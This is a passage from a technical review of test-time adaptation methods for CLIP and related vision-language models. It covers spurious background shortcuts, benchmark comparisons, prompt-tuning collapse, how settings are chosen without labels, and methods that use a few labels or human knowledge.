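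The switch was on for 99.9% of queries on a dataset of faces and for 0.1% on ImageNet. The two datasets are easy to tell apart, because ImageNet consists mostly of objects and animals. The formula measures how strongly the attribute is present in the best match, not whether the attribute caused the match. For example, CLIP may find a picture of a doctor because of the white coat, and the picture will still match texts about men or women. On FACET, a dataset of people in everyday scenes, the switch sometimes stayed off when it was needed, because prominent objects or scenery outweighed the person.

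How well the correction works also depends on how visible the attribute is. When a correction learned from another dataset was applied to the smaller-patch version of CLIP's base model, skew on FACET fell from 0.478 to 0.053 for gender but only from 0.744 to 0.742 for age. Han and colleagues suggest that age depends on fine facial details, which are harder to see at a distance, while hair and clothing still give clues to gender.

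ImageNet accuracy was higher than unadapted CLIP's 68.31%, but most of that gain came from computing the reward with a larger CLIP model. With a reward model of the same size, accuracy was 68.74% and gender skew fell just as much. The switch therefore limits the damage from a correction whose target is already known.

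## Tests on natural data, long streams and larger models

Most tests of test-time adaptation use photographs, drawings or corrupted images that differ from the training data in several ways at once. These tests have no planted shortcut, and nobody has recorded which context misleads the model, if any does. They are closer to ordinary use, but a higher score on them has more possible explanations.

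### More than 20 methods on one CLIP model

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods using shared code and the same CLIP model. Their benchmark, TTABC, has four parts. The first tests natural shifts with four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that models trained on ImageNet often get wrong. The second uses ten other datasets for more specialised tasks, such as distinguishing car models or textures. The third applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet at the highest severity, and the fourth reorders the images so that those of the same class arrive close together.

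The table gives average accuracy on the first three parts for six of the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| TPT | The prompt, for one image at a time | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | The class vectors, for one image at a time | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| ZERO | Nothing; it combines predictions on confident views | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
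| OnZeta | Running estimates based on earlier images | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| DeYO | The normalisation layers | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |

TPT gained 2.7 points on natural shifts and almost nothing on corruptions. DeYO, the method that shuffles image patches, did best on corruptions but gained less than a point elsewhere. Huang and colleagues argue that this is because noise and blur change an image's low-level statistics, which the normalisation layers can rescale but prompt tuning leaves unchanged.

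TPT's average change on corruptions was near zero because losses on some offset gains on others. It lost about four points on each of the three kinds of random noise and gained between 0.3 and 2.3 points on each of the other twelve corruptions. The average change is not always near zero. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) reports that TPT raised accuracy from 59.0% to 62.8% on a corrupted set of small pictures in ten classes, and from 39.6% to 41.1% on corrupted ImageNet with a larger CLIP model.

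Mint, their own method, reached 71.0% and 47.0% on the same two tests. It adjusts the normalisation layers so that the average image vectors of the predicted classes move further apart. Bao and colleagues prove that a step in this direction gives more weight to the features that determine the class, provided the pseudo-labels are good enough. With one background feature $b$, their requirement for the background amounts to

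$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat y,y)^2\ge\mathrm{corr}(\hat y,b)^2$$

where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $y$ the true class. The model's predictions must follow the class at least as closely as they follow the background. A similar condition applies to noise, and the proof assumes that the background is unrelated to the class in the new data. These are close to the conditions for self-training, and checking them takes labels.

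### More steps, more views, or a simple vote

TPT's gains could come from the gradient step or from the choice of views used in that step. Huang and colleagues varied the two separately on ImageNet-A. The table shows the gain in accuracy from each change.

| Change | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 gradient steps instead of one | 4.1 points | 0.7 points |
| More views, with one step | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
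| Keeping only the most confident 10% of views | 3.0 points | 7.7 points |

They conclude that the views matter more than the optimisation. That is plainly right for TPS. With TPT, however, the extra steps gained slightly more than either of the other changes, though they took 15 times as long. Step size also matters. TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A ranged from 47.4% to 52.7% across the learning rates they tried, and the lowest figure is slightly below unadapted CLIP's 47.9%.

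The comparison between TPT and TPS isn't quite even, because TPS starts from class descriptions written partly by GPT-4, while TPT starts from "a photo of a". At the lowest learning rate, where one step changes little, TPS already scored 52.0% on ImageNet-A and TPT 48.1%, so the better descriptions probably account for about four points of TPS's advantage over unadapted CLIP.

ZERO omits the gradient step. In these tests it kept the prompt fixed and combined the predictions from the most confident 30% of the views. It beat TPT by one point on natural shifts, came within a point of it on the specialised tasks and lost by 2.6 points on corruptions. Combining views can therefore match TPT's tuning on natural photographs, so a gain from TPT on them is not evidence that the prompt has learned to ignore anything.

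None of the shifts in TTABC isolates spurious context. ImageNet-A comes closest, since its pictures include unusual backgrounds, but they also include unusual poses and viewpoints. A crop that enlarges a small animal can improve the prediction even if the background did not cause the error.

Results on specialised tasks also cast doubt on the idea that TPT works mainly by directing CLIP towards the object. TPT gained 2.9 points on SUN397, where the surroundings are the right answer because the labels are types of scene. It gained 2.2 points on textures, but its accuracy on pet breeds and aircraft barely moved. If TPT worked mainly by focusing on the object, one would expect it to help more with pets and aircraft than with scenes. It seems more likely that TPT averages out uncertainty between views, which would help with any label that several crops support.

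### Why confidence can track accuracy and still mislead

TTABC also supports the assumption behind entropy minimisation. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between average entropy and accuracy across batches of images, so the model did worse on the batches where it was less confident. But Lee and colleagues found that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident predictions were the least accurate.

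Both can be true, because the first result compares whole batches and the second compares images within one unusual group. Suppose a stream contains four kinds of picture, and two batches mix them in different proportions (all the numbers are invented):

| Kind of picture | Entropy | Accuracy | Share of batch 1 | Share of batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual surroundings, clear | 0.20 | 95% | 85% | 45% |
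| Usual surroundings, blurred | 0.67 | 60% | 5% | 45% |
| Misleading surroundings, prominent | 0.20 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Misleading surroundings, faint | 0.67 | 60% | 5% | 5% |

Batch 1 has an average entropy of 0.25 and an accuracy of 87%, while batch 2 has an average entropy of 0.44 and an accuracy of 73%. Any other mix of clear and blurred pictures would fall on the same line of accuracy against entropy, so entropy predicts accuracy perfectly across such batches. But among the pictures with misleading surroundings, the model gets 10% of the confident half right and 60% of the uncertain half. These pictures make up too small and constant a share of each batch to affect the comparison between batches.

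A batch in which misleading surroundings were common would not fit the pattern. If 45% of the pictures were clear and in their usual surroundings, 45% had prominent misleading surroundings, and the other two kinds made up 5% each, accuracy would fall to 53%, but average entropy would still be 0.25, as in batch 1. A high correlation on a benchmark therefore shows that confidence follows the kinds of difficulty that vary in that benchmark. TTABC includes a wide range of blur and noise but has no controlled variation in reversed contexts.

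TPT relies on a third comparison, between views of a single picture. On ImageNet-A, filtering the views by entropy raised accuracy by three points, which is direct evidence that confidence helps in this comparison. On Waterbirds and the camel and deer images, a procedure that included the same filter lowered worst-group accuracy.

### Which answers adaptation changes

A method's average gain is the share of images whose answers it corrects minus the share whose answers it spoils. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, counted these separately by comparing CLIP's answer to each image before and after TPT. On ImageNet and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, the answers for more than 90% of the images stayed right, stayed wrong or went from right to wrong. Across 15 datasets, TPT typically corrected the answers for about 5% of the images or less.

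On ImageNet, TPT raised accuracy from 66.72% to 68.88%. If it corrected 5% of the pictures, it must have spoiled nearly 3%.

Jiang and colleagues therefore propose first checking whether an image needs prompt tuning. Their score, cross-augmentation similarity (CAS), measures how closely the confident views agree with CLIP's prediction for the original picture. If they all agree, tuning would change little, so the method keeps the original answer. Skipping about 85% of the images cut the running time on ImageNet from 7.76 to 2.55 hours, and accuracy rose slightly, to 69.03%.

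That saving is useful, but the score is much better at finding pointless adaptations than harmful ones. A perfect rule would keep every correction and avoid every spoiled answer. With the 5% assumed above, it would reach about 71.7%, so CAS achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the pictures that CLIP classified correctly before TPT and wrongly after it. The case study describes them as very sensitive to alteration, so that the altered views lose the cue that let CLIP classify the original correctly. An appendix reports instead that the views mostly agree with the original prediction, as they do when TPT leaves the answer unchanged. The first account fits TPT's objective better, because if every confident view supports the correct class, lowering the entropy of their average should strengthen that class. The first account would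 also explain why CAS has trouble separating pictures that TPT will spoil from those it will correct, since the views would disagree with the original prediction in both cases.

The images that stay misclassified are more relevant to shortcuts. In the case study, their views get the same wrong label, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to stable but biased representations that augmentation can't fix. A spider on a beach, with sand in every crop, could easily be one of these images. CAS would skip it because its crops are consistently labelled "crab", and adapting to it would only make CLIP more certain of that label.

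Jiang and colleagues also found that TPT, ZERO and two other methods agreed on whether adaptation helped for more than 90% of images, and infer that whether it helps depends mostly on the image. The high agreement is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because two methods that each help 5% of images would still agree on 90% even if they never helped the same image.

Newer models may gain less from TPT. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP, another model that matches images to text. They used a score that averages accuracy over different rates of skipping. On this score, CAS beat random skipping by 1.13 points for CLIP with TPT, but by only 0.27 points for SigLIP. Choosing the right images to adapt can matter only if adaptation changes the results, so TPT probably did less for SigLIP.

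### What happens when the prompt is never reset

TPT restores the original prompt after every image. Keeping the changes might let it learn from the whole stream, so Huang and colleagues removed the resets and ran TPT on ImageNet-A. Accuracy fell from 50.6% over the first 500 images to 41.2% over the next 500 and 17.4% over the 500 after that, and was about 3% by the end of the stream.

To find the cause, they used the true labels to choose which views the method learned from, but kept the objective of lowering entropy. In one run they used only views that CLIP had classified correctly, and in others they replaced some of these with misclassified views of the same picture.

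| Views used for tuning | First 500 images | Second 500 | Last 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT's usual choice | 50.6% | 41.2% | 3.3% |
| Only correctly classified views | 64.1% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| 10% replaced by misclassified views | 63.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| 20% replaced | 64.2% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| 50% replaced | 29.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

So thousands of accumulated updates are not harmful in themselves, and a modest share of wrong views does little damage. With too many wrong views, however, the errors compound. A wrong update changes the starting prompt for the next image, which makes the same mistake more likely, and the filter keeps the resulting views if their predictions are confident. Minimising entropy does not prevent this, because a prompt that confidently gave every image the same class would have very low entropy.

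This seems to conflict with the results of Press and colleagues, who found that adapting with Tent on corrupted images still helped after they removed every image that the model initially got right. The results may differ because the methods adjust different things. Tent rescales signals inside the image encoder, and one rescaling can suit all images with the same noise, whatever they show. A prompt changes how the classes are represented, so a wrong pseudo-label can do more direct harm. Tent's gains also turned into losses when Press and colleagues kept adapting the model for long enough.

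Errors caused by a shortcut could be worse than those in the table, because they tend to push the prompt in the same direction. A stream of deer in deserts would keep moving it towards "camel". The tolerance for 20% of wrong views comes from pictures with many different problems, and may not apply to shortcut errors.

Resetting the prompt at intervals slows the collapse, and shorter intervals work better. HisTPT, a successor to TPT, instead uses stored information from earlier images. It scored 49.8% over the first 500 images and 51.8% over the last 500 without resets, so the memory prevented the collapse. But it averaged 57.07% over the natural shifts, slightly below unadapted CLIP. Mint resets the image encoder after each batch but carries forward running averages of the image vectors and update directions.

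A method's stability can also depend on the model. BATCLIP adjusts normalisation layers throughout the stream. With the transformer version of CLIP, it raised average accuracy on natural shifts from 57.20% to 57.46%, but with the convolutional version, ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy from 40.71% to 19.88%.

The order of the images can be informative, because if a camera photographs one species at a time, a doubtful picture probably shows the same species as its neighbours. Most methods in TTABC did not use this and stayed close to unadapted CLIP. Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, predict a whole batch together, and reached 53.5% and 71.0% when all the pictures of each class arrived in one block. This is the idea behind Sun and colleagues' adjustment for class frequencies, and it has a similar weakness. If CLIP mistakes most deer in a batch for camels because of the sand,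 the batch will seem to consist of camels, and the few deer it recognised may be relabelled "camel" too.

### Animals in unusual places

The CounterAnimal photographs come closer to testing whether a model relies on context. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divided the pictures of each animal by background. CLIP recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow, where people usually photograph them, and 70.91% of those on grass.

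The 45 animals match classes in ImageNet (*SwordBench*, 2026), so the same photographs can also test models trained on ImageNet labels. *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, the dataset's project page, reports that these models were more robust than CLIP, even though CLIP had a reputation for being more robust. It argues that earlier tests may have missed the shortcuts CLIP takes because they were designed mainly around ImageNet models.

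CounterAnimal may err in the other direction. *Concept Regions Matter* describes it as dividing the pictures into easy and hard sets according to CLIP's own accuracy. If CLIP and another model rely equally on backgrounds but make different mistakes, CLIP will lose more accuracy on the hard set, because researchers chose the backgrounds on which CLIP does badly. The comparison between the two kinds of model is therefore less secure than the finding that CLIP's accuracy varies with the background.

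An animal in an unusual setting may also look smaller or hold a different pose. To address this, *Concept Regions Matter* edits pictures to create COVAR, a dataset of controlled variants, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP. People rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the main object, according to the paper's supplement. This makes it easier to attribute a change in a model's answer to the edit. In the same evaluation, people preferred the paper's heatmaps to three alternatives, including Grad-CAM, in 91.2% of comparisons. But they were asked to choose the map that best showed the features relevant to the class, so they would tend to favour one that highlighted the bear even if the model had used the snow.

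Researchers have tested corrections on CounterAnimal, but not TPT-style ones. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) corrects attention heads, which are components of CLIP's image encoder, using either group labels or CLIP's own guesses at the groups. It leaves out CelebA because it found no significant gender bias there in unadapted CLIP, which is a reason for caution about the CelebA gains in the previous section. *SwordBench* tests ways of steering image representations, using CounterAnimal's common photographs for training and validation and the uncommon ones for the final test.

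To know how prompt tuning would affect CLIP's predictions for the polar bear on grass, one would need TPT's accuracy on both halves of the dataset, which these experiments don't provide. If TPT added 2.7 points to each half, CLIP would be more accurate, but the gap between snow and grass would stay the same.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

A language model can also train on unlabelled questions during use. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, the model writes many answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewards each attempt that reached this answer, so the model becomes more likely to give it again.

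Other methods lower the entropy of the model's predictions as it generates text. This makes likely continuations more likely, so these methods don't need to compare final answers. Tent does something similar with image classes.

Suppose that a question resembles a well-known puzzle, with one detail changed. The familiar wording then plays the part of the beach. With invented numbers, 60% of the model's attempts give the answer to the familiar puzzle, 30% give the correct one and 10% give another wrong answer. If the model assigns each final answer $k$ a score and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ with a softmax, the expected reward from the vote pushes each score in proportion to

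$$p_k\,(r_k-p_m)$$

where $m$ is the majority answer, and $r_k$ is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. Lowering the entropy $H$ of the same probabilities pushes each score in proportion to $p_k(\log p_k+H)$.

| Final answer | Probability | Push from the vote | Push from lower entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but wrong | 60% | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Correct | 30% | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Another wrong answer | 10% | −0.06 | −0.14 |

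Both objectives strengthen the familiar mistake and weaken the correct answer. Drawing more attempts doesn't help. If there are two possible answers and each attempt is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among five independent attempts is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote among 51 about 93%.

Voting works much better when the mistakes are unrelated. If 30% of the attempts are correct and the other 70% are spread over many different answers, the correct answer wins the vote. In arithmetic, for example, slips in different places often lead to different results. Voting works less well when a shortcut leads many attempts to the same wrong answer.

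In the tests on online comments, SHOT, which also learns from pseudo-labels, sharply lowered worst-group accuracy. This is some evidence from language, but the model was a classifier, and a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to detect the changed detail. Researchers could directly test models that answer questions about pictures by running a benchmark of misleading images, such as MVI-Bench (2026), before and after adaptation.

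### Robots and the camera image

A vision-language-action model receives an instruction, camera images and the robot's own position, and outputs the robot's next movement. It can rely on the wrong input, for example by following its usual motion and making too little use of the camera images. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to correct this during use, without retraining the model.

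At each moment, their method runs the model three times: with all its inputs, with the camera image blanked out and with the position data blanked out. If $a$ is the normal movement and $a_0$ the one without the camera, then $\Delta=a-a_0$ is the camera's effect. When this effect is smaller than a threshold, the method strengthens it:

$$a'=a+0.08\,\Delta$$

The method also adds a small, limited correction based on the position data. The threshold is roughly the average size of the camera's effect in the unadapted model, so the method acts when the model uses vision less than usual.

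In simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate of four robot models by 0.45 to 1.4 percentage points, from starting rates above 95%. Reversing the direction of the correction for one of them lowered success from 96.25% to 95.05%, so the direction matters. With a real two-armed robot, the success rate on tasks such as folding clothes and sweeping up rose from 56.5% to 75.3%. Each task had few trials. In the longest task, which required putting five objects in a drawer in order, complete successes rose from none to two out of six.

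The closest test to a context shift used simulations that varied the background, lighting, table texture and distracting objects. The success rate rose from 72.57% to 78.90%. But the camera already accounted for 93% of the combined effect of the two inputs in this setting, so it is hard to explain the gain by saying that the robot had not been using its camera.

Blanking the whole image also can't separate the object's effect from that of its surroundings. Suppose the camera's effect is the sum of a part due to a mug and a part due to the table, $\Delta=\Delta_{\text{mug}}+\Delta_{\text{table}}$. The correction increases both parts by 8%. If the robot reaches to the left because mugs usually stand on the left of that kind of table, the method will strengthen that tendency along with any real response to the mug.

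Zhang and colleagues mention two other methods that make narrower comparisons. CAG compares the robot's movement with the movement it would make without the instruction, because some models act on the scene and ignore the instruction. TAG compares the robot's movement with the movement it would make if the object were erased from the picture. This could separate the mug from the table, but the part of the picture to erase must be identified first.

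## Where human knowledge enters label-free methods

The methods that gained most on planted shortcuts also require outside information to identify which features to ignore. Unlabelled data alone cannot show which feature is causal, so a method that reliably favours the causal one must get that information elsewhere, even if it is "label-free" in the sense that nobody labelled the test images one by one.

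### Knowledge that does not come as labels

Class names are the easiest source of human knowledge to overlook. For a photo of a gull on a lake, they determine whether the task is to classify the bird or the water.

The class names a person types in determine whether CLIP uses its ability to recognise the bird or the background. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind the CAS score) reports results for both tasks on Waterbirds. When asked for the kind of bird, the larger CLIP model was right for 43.2% of the worst group. When asked for the background, with texts such as "a photo of a bird on water", it was right for at least 72.0% of every group.

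Other methods receive their information in other ways:

| Source | Example | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A segmenter | SEraser treats everything outside the animal's box as context | The surroundings don't determine the class |
| Alterations for a known nuisance | TACT changes the stain colour of tissue images and adds sentences about demographic groups to comments | Neither change affects the label |
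| Reference images | SEraser uses pictures of aircraft for a task about birds | Aircraft share the sky with birds but belong to none of the classes |
| A list of attributes | RoboShot asks a language model which concepts could mislead CLIP | The language model knows what is irrelevant to the task |
| The choice of test classes | SEraser's tests on natural photographs focus on classes that CLIP finds hard | These are the cases that need correcting |

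Ma and colleagues openly describe the segmenter as simulating an expert's annotation. Liu and colleagues took the stain and microphone alterations from earlier research into which changes suit such data.

The choice of test classes affects the reported gain, though it doesn't help the method. Finding the classes that CLIP gets wrong requires labels. A user without labels can't tell whether their classes are among them, so they can't assume they will see a gain like SEraser's, which was nearly 20 points on ten Tiny-ImageNet classes.

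### Settings chosen with the test labels

Adaptation methods also have settings, such as the learning rate. TACT's settings are the number of altered copies and the number of directions to remove. Liu and colleagues tried every combination of eight values for the number of copies and 16 for the number of directions, 128 in all, and used the test labels to choose the best. They tuned every competing method the same way, within the ranges given in that method's paper.

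This is a reasonable way to compare what the methods can achieve, since with default settings a method might lose only because its defaults suit a different dataset. But the scores overstate what a user would get, because a user has no test labels to find the best combination.

Even the comparison isn't perfectly fair, since a method with more settings has more chances to score well. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good, but each score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of eight scores will then be about 1.4 points too high on average, and the best of 16 about 1.8.

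*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of making this choice without test labels. The table gives accuracy on corrupted pictures in 100 classes, where the unadapted model scored 53.55%.

| Method | Chosen with all test labels | With 100 test labels | On another dataset | By lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 60.16% | 59.17% | 59.56% | 5.32% |
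| EATA | 62.44% | 61.95% | 61.86% | 21.01% |
| SAR | 60.01% | 59.26% | 45.65% | 11.68% |
| MEMO | 61.28% | 60.87% | 61.08% | 61.03% |

Choosing settings by entropy worked very badly for the first three methods. Low entropy can mean that the model has collapsed, as with TPT when it is never reset. MEMO avoids this problem by resetting the model after each image. Choosing settings with a hundred labels recovered nearly all of the possible gain for all four methods. Averaged over five datasets, EATA ranked second of seven methods and Tent sixth when settings were chosen using the test labels, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five rules that didn't use those labels.

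Entropy can also fail to separate good runs from bad ones when none has collapsed. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, below the average of the five.

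The choice of settings also matters for planted shortcuts. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods in a shared benchmark and found that settings are very hard to choose, because each update changes the model used on the next batch. On Waterbirds and coloured digits, Tent and SHOT improved on the unadapted model only when the researchers chose settings using information that a user wouldn't have. The DeYO study found that Tent made the model worse on both datasets, so whether Tent helps or harms can depend on the settings and the starting model.

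Results on these two datasets have since improved. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.54 points above DeYO on the digits and 1.37 points above it on Waterbirds. But choosing settings is still a problem, and even DeYO used different ones for the two datasets.

Background labels can enter in the same way. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares training methods that don't need background labels for the training images. One of them, JTT, gives extra weight to images that a first model got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% when they were chosen by average accuracy. LfF, another of these methods, fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. Much of the methods' apparent success therefore depended on having background labels for validation.

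### Choosing settings without labels

One label-free approach compares models with each other. When the rate at which pairs of models agree on shifted images is plotted against their agreement on ordinary images, the points often lie on a straight line. Accuracy tends to follow nearly the same line. A researcher can therefore fit the line using agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on labelled ordinary ones. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) found that adaptation makes the pattern more reliable. On corrupted images in ten classes, choosing settings by their estimated accuracy came within 1% of the best accuracy.

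That is impressive, but the theory behind it assumes that adaptation leaves only a simple rescaling of the features. A reversed shortcut may not fit that assumption. In the shape and colour example, the rate of agreement would also be the same whether shape or colour had reversed.

A cautious user might want the option of not adapting. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) included the unadapted model among the candidates when testing SHOT on pictures in different styles. This barely helped, because the label-free scores failed to select the unadapted model when adaptation had made the model worse. For medical image segmentation, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) warns that entropy and consistency fluctuate too much to guide the choice reliably across hospitals.

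Sometimes the missing information is in the order of the test data rather than in the labels. Jhawar and Wang presented the same corrupted pictures either in random order or with similar classes close together. The best of five actions, one of which was not to adapt, changed with the order in 157 of 270 such pairs, and a selector that ignores order can't detect this. On pictures from different visual domains, the best action changed in 33 of 36 pairs.

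The researchers then gave a selector 11 numbers describing how the unadapted model's predictions changed through the stream. On the pictures from different domains, it chose the best action 93.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for a selector that ignored order. However, they had trained the selector on other streams for which they knew each action's accuracy. Using order gave no advantage in tests on corrupted pictures with more random streams.

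If labels are available, researchers can avoid using an image's own label to choose the settings for that image. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) divides its data into five parts and chooses the settings for each part using the other four. This removes the advantage of settings that happen to suit the images they were chosen on, but it still requires labelled images from the test task. The paper's comparison seems more likely to favour its own rule, since only that rule has settings fitted to the task. The paper argues the opposite, because it leaves the competing method at its published settings.

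The same audit uses the true labels to find the best possible selection of views, which it calls an upper bound and "not a method". It can then report a small gain as a share of the largest possible gain, 4.5% in one case. Scores based on the best settings for a test set would be less misleading if papers also presented them as upper bounds.

### When broad knowledge is cheaper than labels

The best defence of these methods is that supplying broad knowledge takes much less work than labelling individual examples. One decision about stain colour covered 85,054 tissue images in the TACT study, and a short list of sentences covered 133,782 comments. A pathologist who knows that the stain is irrelevant only has to say so once. That knowledge may also apply at another hospital, whereas labels for old images may not.

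Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), the method of Jiang and colleagues, shows how far one piece of knowledge can go. It works as follows:

1. A person names the possible contexts, such as a forest and water.
2. CLIP assigns each training image to one of them.
3. The known class and the inferred context together place the image in a group.
4. The method tunes a prompt on the labelled images, as CoOp does, but gives some groups more weight.

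With $N_g$ for the number of images in group $g$ and $\bar p_g$ for the average probability of the correct class, the initial weight of each image is

$$w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\,e^{\eta(1-\bar p_g)}$$

Small groups and groups with poor predictions therefore count for more, and the constant $\eta$ controls how much prediction quality matters. The method then balances the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the larger CLIP model.

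| Method | Context labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | None | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| CoOp | None | 58.4% | 23.9% |
| DPT | Inferred by CLIP | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Group-robust prompt tuning | True labels | 87.4% | 88.9% |

Ordinary prompt tuning made results much worse on CelebA, even with the correct class labels. DPT with inferred contexts scored within a point of the method that used true contexts. So on Waterbirds, naming two backgrounds was nearly as useful as labelling the background of all 4,795 training images.

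This result is better than one might expect. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land and roughly 1,060 on water, so if CLIP misread a tenth of the water backgrounds as land, it would wrongly add about 100 pictures to the group of 56. The result suggests that the weights can work despite many such errors.

However, DPT is not a test-time method. It needs a class label for every training image, because the "without annotations" in the paper's title refers only to the context. A person must also suspect the right context and name it. When Jiang and colleagues instead clustered the image vectors to find the groups without naming the context, the inferred backgrounds were right for only 17.9% of images in the worst group.

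To show that broad knowledge carries over to new tasks, researchers would have to fix everything in advance, including the prompts, alterations, thresholds and learning rates. They would then test the method on tasks not used to develop it, some with shortcuts that nobody had described to it. In some of these tasks, the usual assumption should be wrong, for example because colour or the background determines the label. The comparison should also account for human effort, so if describing the context takes ten minutes, the method should be compared with spending ten minutes labelling images.

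Part of this protocol already exists. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes choosing all settings on one set of corrupted images and then testing on other datasets. Results from Cygert and colleagues show that this can work for Tent and EATA, but SAR performed worse than the unadapted model. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared methods on CLIP using their recommended settings and one common prompt, and found that recent methods improved accuracy only marginally. The evidence that such knowledge transfers is therefore encouraging in some cases but not yet general.

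### What one label can settle

In the shape and colour example, a few labels greatly improve accuracy. If someone labels one round blue object from the new batch as class A, the probability that shape is causal rises from 50% to 94%. Classifying by whichever feature the label supports gives an expected accuracy of 76%, compared with 50% without the label. A majority vote over three such labels raises expected accuracy to 79%, close to the maximum of 80%.

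Labelling an image helps only if the competing explanations disagree about its class. A round red object is equally likely to belong to either class whichever feature reversed, so its label would not show which one did.

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, finds such images automatically. Suppose the training pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would both be right every time. A labelled picture of a cow in the desert would separate them, but first there have to be two classifiers to choose between. DivDis works in four steps:

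1. Train a network with two outputs, called heads, both of which must classify the labelled training images correctly.
2. At the same time, make the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting as independent of each other as possible.
3. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most.
4. Label a few of these and keep the head that gets more of them right.

Step 2 minimises the mutual information between the predictions $a$ and $b$ of the two heads:

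$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer on every new image. The mutual information between their predictions would then be 0.69 nats for two equally common classes, the same as if the heads always agreed. It is zero when the predictions are independent, as they would be for perfect bird and background classifiers on the Waterbirds test set.

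The new data must therefore also contain a mix of animal and background combinations. In Ma and colleagues' generated pictures, every background is swapped, so an animal head and a background head would always disagree, and step 2 would push the method away from the pair of heads it needs.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no birds on the wrong background. With 16 labels used to choose between its candidate classifiers, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%. Choosing between two ordinary, independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so the labels alone didn't explain the result. If both candidates rely on the background, no label can select one that relies on the bird. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that used 128 labels for training.

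DivDis is less convincing on the standard version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% whether average or worst-group accuracy was used to choose its settings. JTT reached 81.1% with group labels, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis also has to train on labelled data, so it can't be applied directly to a CLIP model that comes without any. A CLIP user could instead compare predictions from several prompts, such as the original, TPT's and SEraser's, and label a few pictures on which they differ.

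Shamsi and colleagues also keep several versions of a model and encourage them to differ, but they average the predictions instead of using labels to choose. This improved on single-model adaptation by 2–3% when images arrived one at a time. Like voting, averaging works best when the models' mistakes are unrelated. If one model classifies by the animal and the other by the background, averaging their predictions gives no clear answer for the cow in the desert.

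### Deciding whether to adapt at all

A few labels can also show whether an adaptation is doing harm. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the robot method) proposes a controller called PORTAL. For each batch, PORTAL chooses among several sets of predictions, including those of the unchanged model. Since all the predictions are fixed before anyone provides a label, each label tests every set at once. PORTAL requests labels where they could change the choice, and stops when no remaining label could do so or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.

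One candidate recomputes the network's normalisation statistics on each batch and averages the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well on PACS when the images arrived in mixed order, but when they arrived class by class, its accuracy fell to 22.58%, below the unchanged model's 50.88%. A likely reason is that normalisation removes what the images in a batch have in common, which in a batch of dogs includes much of what identifies a dog.

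PORTAL reached 51.28% on the same stream. That is 29 points better than always adapting but only 0.4 points better than never adapting, so the labels mainly prevented the damage that constant adaptation would have caused. The test used a conventional network trained on photographs rather than CLIP, and the stream had no deliberately added misleading backgrounds.

In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared always using a particular adaptation with using it only when the labels showed it was better. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the model without that adaptation.

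| Stream | Always adapt | Adapt when labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | −5.80 points | +2.26 points |
| VLCS (photographs from several sources) | −11.26 points | −0.35 points |
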